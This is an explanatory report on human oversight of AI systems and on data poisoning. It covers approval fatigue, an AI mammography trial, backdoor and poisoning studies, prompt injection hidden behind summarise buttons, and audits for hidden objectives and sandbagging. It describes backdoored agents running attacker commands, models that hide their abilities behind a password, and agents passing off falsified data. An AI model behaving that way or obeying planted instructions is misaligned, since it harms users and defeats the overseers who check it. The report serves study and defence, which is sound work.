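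Professional developers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reading the code carefully does not protect against a command that deletes a database, since the deletion may leave no trace in the code.

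Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to skip close review. Of this group, 70% often approved some actions without it, compared with 43% of the others. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported skipping close review more than other developers did. The first difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own behavior.

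### Rare faults, lack of time and loss of skill

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start, so tiredness may not explain the whole drop. But with every harmless request, overseers also come to expect that the next one will probably be harmless, and by the fiftieth they are used to approving them.

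*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

Even an alert overseer can run out of time. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Those who looked for the AI's particular weaknesses, or concentrated on borderline marks, felt better about the job. No group had more time, so the workshops show how people cope with a tight limit but not how many errors they miss because of it.

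Software developers face the same problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents produced. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Developers also often have other work to do while the agent runs, and earlier research on automation found that people watch a system less closely when they are busy with other tasks.

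Skill disappears more slowly and is harder to measure. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to point out adenomas. They looked only at examinations done without the tool, and found that doctors detected at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

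A drop of six percentage points in so short a time would be serious if the tool caused it. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months. It also measured how well doctors search unaided, which is not quite the same as how well they check an AI's findings. An overseer whose tool fails does have to work unaided, though, like the plant operators Bainbridge described in 1983.

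### How a Swedish trial divided radiologists' attention

Breast screening has all three problems. Fewer than ten in every thousand women screened have breast cancer, radiologists are in short supply, and reading mammograms well takes practice. In Sweden, two radiologists usually read every mammogram as a safeguard.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, tested a different arrangement by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the scans with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. Lund University explains that the AI also marked suspicious findings on the image.

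Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so AI improved detection without increasing the rate of false alarms. Screening with AI also took less work. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings, according to ecancer.

The effect on interval cancers is less certain. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of 12% that could be due to chance. Combined with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the additional cancers may therefore have been slow-growing ones that would not have caused trouble for years, although screening with AI also found more invasive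 cancers, which have begun to spread into surrounding tissue.

Under the standard arrangement, radiologists spend most of their second readings on women who are almost certainly healthy. The AI moved those readings to a small group in which cancer was much more common. This helps oversight because an overseer who expects to find something is in a better position than one who has seen hundreds of clear scans in a row. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same tendency across their 2026 collection of studies, in which people and AI did better together when they divided the work. They caution that this is a correlation between studies that differ in many other ways.

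The trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, and it had no group in which the AI read scans alone. It also could not show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the images. A weakness of the arrangement is that if the AI gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer, only one radiologist will see the scan, and that radiologist will know the score was low. The trial's results suggest this did not happen often enough to cancel the benefit. They are less reassuring about a fault that appeared after the trial, such as one caused by a new scanner or by an attacker.

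### When overseers did well

The bird pictures are still the simplest case in which oversight helped, because people were better at the task than the AI and improved on its results. As AI systems get better, fewer tasks will be like that. An overseer who is worse than the AI overall needs some other advantage, perhaps a hint about which outputs to doubt.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such hints on 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

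The rating averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families, so the physicians had a second check that probably did not share all of ChatGPT's weaknesses. The trial cannot show how much each hint contributed, or what would happen if the traffic light were green for a wrong diagnosis. A mistaken green light could well make matters worse.

People also seem to push back more when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes. Users must have rejected many of those plans because they changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong. Still, a plan tells developers what the agent is going to do and why, so they can compare it with what they wanted, which they often can't do with a single command in the middle of the job.

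The survey by Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in the code, less often approved destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. This may simply be because careful people both inspect diffs and review such requests closely.

Some experienced users rely less on approvals and more on watching. New users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and the share grows with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. This shift from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" spares them from approving harmless requests, but it works only for actions slow enough to interrupt.

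Overseers' impressions are a poor guide to which arrangement works. Yan's participants reported a high degree of control under every design, including the standing rules, which let the most overreach through. An organisation that wants to know how often its overseers catch faults will have to plant some and count how many they find.

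## How data poisoning works and what traces it leaves

An organisation that plants faults to test its overseers knows where those faults are, but when an attacker plants faults by poisoning training data, nobody else knows about them. The attacker also chooses where the faults appear, and that choice largely determines what an overseer could notice.

### Why a model learns a planted pattern

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to minimize its average error over the training examples. This calculation does not depend on who supplied an example or whether it is true. If enough false examples share a pattern, learning that pattern reduces the average error, just as learning a true one does.

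Suppose a company trains a simple spam filter on 10,000 emails that people have labelled "spam" or "genuine". For each word, the filter estimates how likely an email containing it is to be spam. It uses the share of those emails labelled "spam", because that estimate has the smallest average squared error. A local bakery's name appears in 40 of the emails, all genuine, so the filter treats the name as a sign of genuine mail. Then a rival slips 160 more emails that mention the bakery into the training data, all labelled "spam". The estimate rises from 0 to 80%, because 160 of the 200 emails with the name are now labelled "spam", and the filter starts blocking the bakery's mail. The training procedure worked as it should, and the rival supplied less than 2% of the data.

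Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the error that training minimises as a weighted average:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) C(θ) + ε P(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ε for the poisoned share of the data. C is the average error on the clean examples and P the average error on the poisoned ones. The attacker first chooses the poisoned examples. The developer, who doesn't know that part of the data is poisoned, then looks for the parameters θ* that make L as small as possible. The attacker's success depends on how the model behaves with parameters θ*, for example on how often the finished filter blocks the bakery.

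Even a tiny ε can be enough if the clean and poisoned examples do not conflict. In the bakery's case they do, so the rival had to outnumber the genuine emails. But suppose an attacker adds 20 emails that look like spam, contain an invented word and are labelled "genuine". No other email contains that word, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the link between the word and genuine mail. The filter can learn this link and judge all other emails as before. Another million clean emails would not change its estimate for the invented word. Real models learn less neatly and need more examples, but the same reasoning helps explain why a very large training set offers less protection than one might expect.

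### Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy

Some attackers want to make a system worse at everything. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning. One method is to mislabel training examples. Switching the labels on a random tenth of the 10,000 emails would weaken all the filter's evidence. Among emails containing a word that had appeared only in spam, the share labelled spam would fall from 100% to about 90%. For a word that had appeared only in genuine mail, it would rise from zero to about 10%.

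Halder and colleagues measured this kind of damage in language models. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the training data was corrupt, then tested both on clean text. The loss of quality roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data, C is a constant, and the exponent *a* determines how fast the damage grows with ε.

Halder and colleagues also proved that under the usual smooth assumptions, the exponent *a* should be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In their models, however, the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. They think this may be because rare examples carry much of the useful information, so a model that learns from them is also more open to poison. They show this in a simplified mathematical model, but for language models it remains a hypothesis.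 In practice, a developer cannot use a standard formula to calculate the share of bad data from a drop in quality.

This is the easiest kind of poisoning for an overseer to notice, because mistakes become more common across ordinary cases. Random audits and counts of how often staff override the system will find them. Recognising the mistakes as an attack is harder, since drift and software faults can look the same. If the data was bad from the start, there is no earlier period of good performance to compare with. A hospital that buys a head-scan tool also lacks the clean twin that Halder and colleagues had for comparison with each poisoned model.

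### Poisoning aimed at particular inputs

The bakery's rival had a narrower aim, and most users of the filter would never notice a problem. Even a complete failure on one small group may barely change the average. Suppose a head-scan tool reads 10,000 scans a year and is right about 95% of the time, and an attacker makes it fail on every patient with a certain implant. If there are 50 such patients, overall accuracy falls by about half a percentage point. A safety officer looking at weekly totals would see nothing unusual. The officer could find the fault by sorting the overrides by type of patient, but with about one such scan a week, it might take a month or two to be sure.

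That method works only if somebody records the right category and finds the pattern suspicious. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a radiology system's training set of a million. The system then misses early lung cancers more often in certain demographic groups. The errors resemble disparities that doctors already know about, so nobody looks for another cause until researchers review the patients' outcomes years later.

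Attackers can target a subject with false information in the same way. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used a language model to write convincing misinformation. They then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with this misinformation. Models trained on the altered data produced more harmful content on both the targeted topics and other medical subjects.

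Alber and colleagues then tested a smaller amount of poisoned data. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, still made models more likely to repeat medical errors. Yet the poisoned models performed as well as the clean ones on the open benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical language models. TechSpot reports that there were five of these benchmarks.

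A benchmark score is an average, like the head-scan tool's accuracy, and probably few of the questions touch on the planted claims. A hospital that chose between two models by their scores would therefore have no reason to avoid the poisoned one. A doctor who knows the subject could still recognise a false claim, but would probably take it for an ordinary hallucination. Consistency may help distinguish the two, because a planted claim should keep returning when people ask about the subject in different words, while a hallucination often changes from one answer to the next.

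### Backdoors and the 250-document study

A backdoor is harder to find, because the system misbehaves only when the input contains the trigger, such as the invented word in the spam filter. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest study of such attacks, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). It concerned pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, which uses huge amounts of text from the public web.

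Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption they would be harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

The planted behaviour was simple and fairly harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is improbable, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated.

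The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It worked on the largest models even though they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the model with 13 billion parameters.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of selected examples. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this attack worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

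The 250-document result has limits. Souly and colleagues left open whether the number stays constant for larger models and more complex behaviour. They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a product, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, and that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a method.

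The number of poisoned documents needed may also depend on what the clean data contains. If the poison teaches a model to produce gibberish after a rare phrase, no clean examples counteract it, as with the invented word in the spam filter. But many true claims counteract a false one about a common drug, as with the emails about the bakery. TechSpot quotes an estimate by Alber and colleagues that an attack like theirs on a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. This estimate assumes that the amount of poison must grow with the amount of training data. The 250-document study doesn't show that this assumption is wrong for medical misinformation.

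### Backdoors that survive later training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up two of the open questions. They planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent runs the attacker's chosen command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned the models into agents through several stages of clean training.

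The backdoor survived in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, that model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests when the trigger was ordinary text that might well appear in a user's request. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in unrelated material. Counting one success in 32 favors the attacker, but a widely used agent would receive the trigger many times. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, reached only 13.1% with the ordinary trigger, so greater size made the attack more effective.

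This attack used roughly half a million poisoned documents, far more than the 2025 study. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once on only 1.4% of the requests, in a single training run. The effect was weak even though they used ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. The harder behaviour, the later clean training or both may explain the difference.

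Without the trigger, the poisoned models showed almost no sign of the poisoning. They ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. After pretraining, the largest ones averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Even many random checks therefore offer little protection if none includes the trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it by chance, unless it is common.

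An overseer will easily notice if the trigger makes the model produce gibberish, but a wrong diagnosis looks like any other mistake. The trigger itself may also be invisible to a person. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists imperceptible patterns in images among the possible forms, along with particular words, sentences and writing styles.

Investigating a single strange output is also difficult. Souly and colleagues found that their models behaved normally when given something similar but not identical to the trigger. A user who rephrases a request after a bad answer may therefore remove the trigger without knowing it, get a good answer and forget the matter. Even the exact input may not reproduce the fault, because the agents that Hu and colleagues studied did not respond to the trigger every time. An organisation that keeps complete inputs and outputs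 can at least compare odd cases later and look for something they share.

An agent's harmful action is easier to observe than its cause, because the agent has to issue a command before it can do any damage, whatever the trigger is. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking actions before they run, through restricted permissions, automatic classifiers or human confirmation of risky operations. Human confirmation depends on the person's attention, and Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

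### Poor data and hidden instructions

Training data can be bad even when no one has tampered with it. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that in 2018, Amazon's facial recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with criminals, and that the false matches disproportionately affected lawmakers of colour. ITPro attributes this to flawed or lopsided data. Medical databases also contain treatments that doctors have since abandoned. A model learns from such data in the same way as from deliberately poisoned data, because the training calculation does not depend on anyone's intent.

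Whether an error came from poor data or an attack hardly matters to a radiologist deciding whether to override one reading, but it matters a great deal to whoever has to repair the system. Errors from poor data usually follow from how somebody collected it, so a tool trained on few scans of children will probably do badly with children. An attacker can cause errors that have no such explanation, or imitate errors that do. If the cause was an attack, the developer also has to find out what else the same person changed.

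Indirect prompt injection is a different problem from data poisoning. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a clinical note, telling any AI system that reads it to ignore its user and do something else. This does not change the system's parameters, and the effect normally ends when the system stops reading the document. The OECD's summary of NIST's current taxonomy lists prompt injection separately from poisoning. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as often the more pressing risk for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

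An overseer has a better chance of tracing misbehavior to a prompt injection than to a backdoor, because the injected instruction is in the material the system has just read. A backdoor's trigger may also be in that material, but it can look like meaningless characters or ordinary text, and the instruction it activates is somewhere in the model's parameters.

If an AI assistant stores notes about its users, a planted instruction can influence its later answers without anyone retraining the model. ITPro reports that Microsoft researchers found 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. The companies had put them behind buttons that offer to summarise a page. The prompts were instructions for the user's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. A user who can read and edit the assistant's stored notes can remove such an instruction.

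### Where poisoned data gets in

Web pages are the most open route, since anyone can publish one, but developers filter the text they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would get through in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They simulated adding comments to pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without posting anything on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections. Of the comments placed there, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of one openly documented pipeline. Together, these rates imply that planted comments would get through on about 0.13% of all pages.

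That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same collection. Advertisements, by contrast, did not get through, because the text that crawlers save does not include their content.

Graf and colleagues also tested the effect of such comments by training models on text favouring one of two competing brands, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, their largest model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the gap from 19 points to less than three. Fine-tuning had a stronger effect in larger models, whereas the backdoors planted by Hu and colleagues became more effective with size. Developers therefore cannot assume that later training will remove earlier poisoning, although it sometimes does.

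Some opponents of AI already try to disrupt its training through the open web. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the output of three tools built for this purpose. One serves deliberately faulty text and code to crawlers, and the other two trap crawlers in endless generated pages. The study found 564 documents from these tools in Common Crawl. It also found one page from a trap tool in FineWeb, a dataset that developers use for pretraining. This shows that such material can reach training data, but not that it has changed how any model behaves.

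Shared and purchased datasets carry a different risk, because the developer relies on somebody else's checks. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, so the images can change after the collection's creators have reviewed them. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of either of two such collections by buying expired web domains for about $60. If the creators recorded a digital fingerprint of each image when they reviewed it, a developer can detect a substituted image by comparing it with that fingerprint.

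Fine-tuning data is less exposed to strangers, but companies often commission it from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could join a contractor's staff. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of web poisoning. Fine-tuning sets are comparatively small, so people can read a larger share of them, and a company that records who wrote each example can check everything a suspect contributor supplied.

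User feedback lets outsiders influence a model after its release. Users' ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy with no attacker involved. A coordinated group could try to change a model's behavior deliberately by rating certain answers up or down. Each rating would look like a normal opinion, so an overseer would have to look for unusual agreement among many accounts.

The last route is through the documents that some systems consult when answering. A hospital's chatbot, for example, might base its replies on a folder of treatment guidelines. If somebody puts a false guideline in the folder, the chatbot will give wrong advice even though its training data was clean. This is poisoning only in a loose sense, because the model learns nothing lasting from the document. It is also the easiest case to investigate. If the chatbot cites its sources, a doctor can open the guideline,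 see that it is false and have it deleted. By contrast, deleting a poisoned web page does not repair a model that has already trained on it, and the developer may have to train a new one from scratch.

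## Whether people can catch data poisoning

Deleting a poisoned document does not repair a model that has already learned from it, so early detection matters. People can look for poisoning in the data before training, in the finished model before release, or in the system's output once others rely on it.

### Reading the training data

A careful reader can recognise many poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues tested this with responses from Poison Fountain, one of the anti-AI tools whose output they had traced to Common Crawl. Website owners forward crawlers' requests to the service, which returns newly generated text or code containing deliberate errors. The researchers collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, and three of them read the same random sample of 322.

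The readers called a document defective if it used a programming interface that does not exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic. They rarely disagreed, and the majority decided when they did. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.92, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They found 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples defective.

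A reader had to follow the logic or know the subject to catch the defects. One program had two instructions swapped, so it saved a blank when it had a value and tried to save the value when it had none. A sports report described a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist.

Developers usually clean their data with software, but the software did not catch these errors. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the public filtering pipeline of StarCoder2, a model that writes code. The pipeline let through 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The pipeline checks whether a file looks like proper code but not whether the program works. Of the audited samples that passed, 65.2% were defective.

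Three text pipelines kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of the service's prose. Most of the rejected documents broke a rule that most words must contain a letter. Genuine technical documentation breaks that rule even more often, so the pipelines did not differ because some were better at finding errors.

The human readers had a large advantage over people who check data for a living, because they knew that every document in their sample came from a poisoning service. The audit therefore gives no false alarm rate. Ordinary code also contains bugs, so a reader who distrusted every bug would throw away a lot of useful data. People still added something, since six language models given the same criteria agreed with the human labels far less than the readers agreed with each other, scoring between 0.16 and 0.57 on a similar scale.

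Planted passages are probably harder to catch when they are carefully written. In a small study in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), reviewers thought fluent planted passages were much more likely to survive a review than clumsy ones.

### How much of the data anyone can read

Suppose a share *f* of the documents is poisoned and somebody reads *n* of them at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned document is

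1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

because each document has a chance of 1 − f of being clean, and the reader sees no poison only if all *n* are clean.

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If those 250 were among 100 million, a person who read 10,000 would have about a 2.5% chance of finding even one. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read 1.2 million. At a minute each, that would take 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work.

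People are less likely to catch poisoned documents in a larger collection. If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays the same, as it did in those experiments, doubling the clean text doubles the amount reviewers have to read without making the attack any harder.

Fine-tuning sets are small enough that a person reading a sample has a chance of catching poisoned examples. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied sets of 5,140 examples, of which 100 were poisoned. Someone who read 150 examples chosen at random from such a set would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. But if the reader recognises only three in ten of the poisoned examples they see, *f* in the formula becomes 0.3*f*, and the chance of recognising at least one falls to 58%.

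| Poisoned documents | Documents read | Share the reader recognises | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 in 100 million | 10,000 | All | 2.5% |
| 250 in 100 million | 1.2 million | All | 95% |
| 100 in 5,140 | 150 | All | 95% |
| 100 in 5,140 | 150 | Three in ten | 58% |
| 100 in 5,140 | About 500 | Three in ten | 95% |

False alarms complicate checking even the small set. A reader who wrongly flags 5% of sound examples would flag about seven in a sample of 150, along with, on average, one poisoned example. Someone would then have to work out which of the eight was poisoned.

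Software could narrow the search, but the filters that Furukawa and Oprea tried performed poorly. The best one missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378. This score combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter finds with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect filter would score 1.

### Searching the finished model

A developer who cannot read all the data can test the model trained on it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial of whether people can find a planted fault this way. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model with the hidden objective of giving whatever answers it had learned would get high scores from reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. The researchers had invented quirks for these programs, such as giving higher scores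 to recipes that contain chocolate, and the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

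This is encouraging for developers but much less so for their customers. A hospital that buys an AI tool is usually in the fourth team's position. The teams also knew they were looking for something, whereas a developer with an ordinary new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The trial shows that such a search can succeed, but with only one model and four teams, it provides little evidence of how often it would.

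Human trials are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

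The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the models. The most useful additional tool, which wrote many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The training method mattered as much as the tools. On the hardest group of models, the agent averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

Behaviour that appeared in many conversations was easy to find. The chatting agent identified an exaggerated concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation, and in one of these the agent found the scepticism in just 1 of 16 runs.

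Finding evidence was also easier than understanding it. One group of models grew increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the behavior for flattery and gave the wrong answer. A human auditor could make the same mistake.

The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger ones may do better. But the researchers planted each behaviour through a short, narrow round of extra training, which may make it easier to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether success in such games carries over to behaviour that nobody planted. That doubt matters less for poisoning, because someone has planted the behaviour. However, an attacker who poisons pretraining data acts long before the model is finished, and later training may make the behaviour harder to provoke.

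An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model carries a planted behaviour, and runs an audit that would find it 58% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. If the audit would find it only 22% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%.

### Noticing poisoning while the system is in use

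Users sometimes notice data poisoning within hours. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Some of them set out to corrupt it, and it was soon posting racist messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Users had produced some of the worst messages by telling Tay to repeat what they wrote, so only part of the episode was poisoning in the strict sense.

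Tay was a very easy case for an overseer because its messages were public and constant, and anyone could see what was wrong with them. A planted medical claim is harder to catch because it appears in a private conversation, only on one subject, and the reader needs expertise to recognise it.

Clinicians have that expertise. When Alber and colleagues tested their poisoned medical models, clinicians checked the output for harmful claims without knowing which model had written it. They found more in the poisoned models' text. So experts who look for harmful claims can find damage that the standard benchmarks missed.

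But the clinicians were judging individual passages, not whether the model was poisoned. The researchers could see the poisoning only by comparing the clinicians' totals for the poisoned models with those for clean ones. A doctor who comes across one false statement in a working day can't make that comparison.

Outsiders can also look for signs of poisoning by tracing the sources a system cites. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the network tried to get AI models to reproduce Russian disinformation. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing domains associated with it. Such a citation gives investigators a specific source to examine, but it does not prove that the material changed a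 model's parameters, because it can come from a live web search.

### AI agents that accept a false dataset

People increasingly ask AI agents to find and analyse data, so more of this checking now falls to software. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested whether such agents notice when a dataset is false. The agents came across the false data while working, not in training, much as a hospital chatbot might consult a false guideline in its folder.

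The researchers took real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and altered copies to support a false conclusion. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI access to the altered copies. To avoid misleading anyone else, they kept the files in private repositories that looked public to the agents. Then, without mentioning any dataset, they asked each agent to research the topic.

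The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84% of 450 runs. In about half of all runs, the final report contained the false findings with no caveat. The agents flagged a problem in 27 runs (6%), and in 23 of those they blamed poor methods or a reporting error rather than tampering.

Asking the agents for a critical analysis reduced the share of reports with a false conclusion from 61% under the simplest instructions to 27% under the most critical. The agents were no better at detecting the false data, but they downloaded it less often and more often dropped it for other reasons, such as unsuitable methods.

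Some of the errors would mislead a human reader too. One agent wrote that the false dataset came from a pre-registered study, one whose plan is published in advance, but no such plan existed. Other agents criticised the genuine dataset's methods because they had read such criticism in notes attached to the false one. A scientist who read only the report would have seen a confident conclusion, an apparently respectable source and a reason to distrust the true data.

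Gyevnár and colleagues doubt that people would do much better, but they tested only software. They also used topics on which researchers disagree, which may have made the software more likely to accept a false result. It might have been less likely to accept a dataset that contradicted basic chemistry.

### Dormant behaviour

In the cases so far, the output is already wrong when somebody checks it. A dormant backdoor doesn't affect the output until something triggers it, so people have to find the fault before it causes any errors they could notice.

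In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could catch a closely related problem, sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, though they had some odd but harmless behaviors. A second group had to work out which models were sandbagging.

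In up to 160 hours of combined work, the investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly concluded that all three sound models were sandbagging. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5 correct answers.

The team began with a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 100%. The false alarms are more surprising. People who expect to find something hidden may see signs of it in any unusual behaviour, and real models have many harmless quirks.

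The exercise was deliberately hard, because the people who prepared the models were trying to win. The investigators did better in a practice round with simpler models. One team and a handful of models are too few to establish a general rate. Even so, the investigators were specialists who had direct access to the models and far more time than an ordinary overseer has.

Sheshadri and colleagues had a similar case among their 56 models, some of which gave only positive feedback to anyone who claimed to be a researcher at Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it discovered the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model tended to invent users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition. The tool succeeded against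 a dormant behaviour, but the condition was an ordinary phrase that the model had seen often in training. A rare string of characters may not appear so easily.

### Data whose effect no reader can see

Even someone with enough time to read all the training data might not catch the poisoning, because there may be no document that contains the false claim. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning.

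*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a second model, the student, only on these lists, which do not mention cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes says it loves cats.

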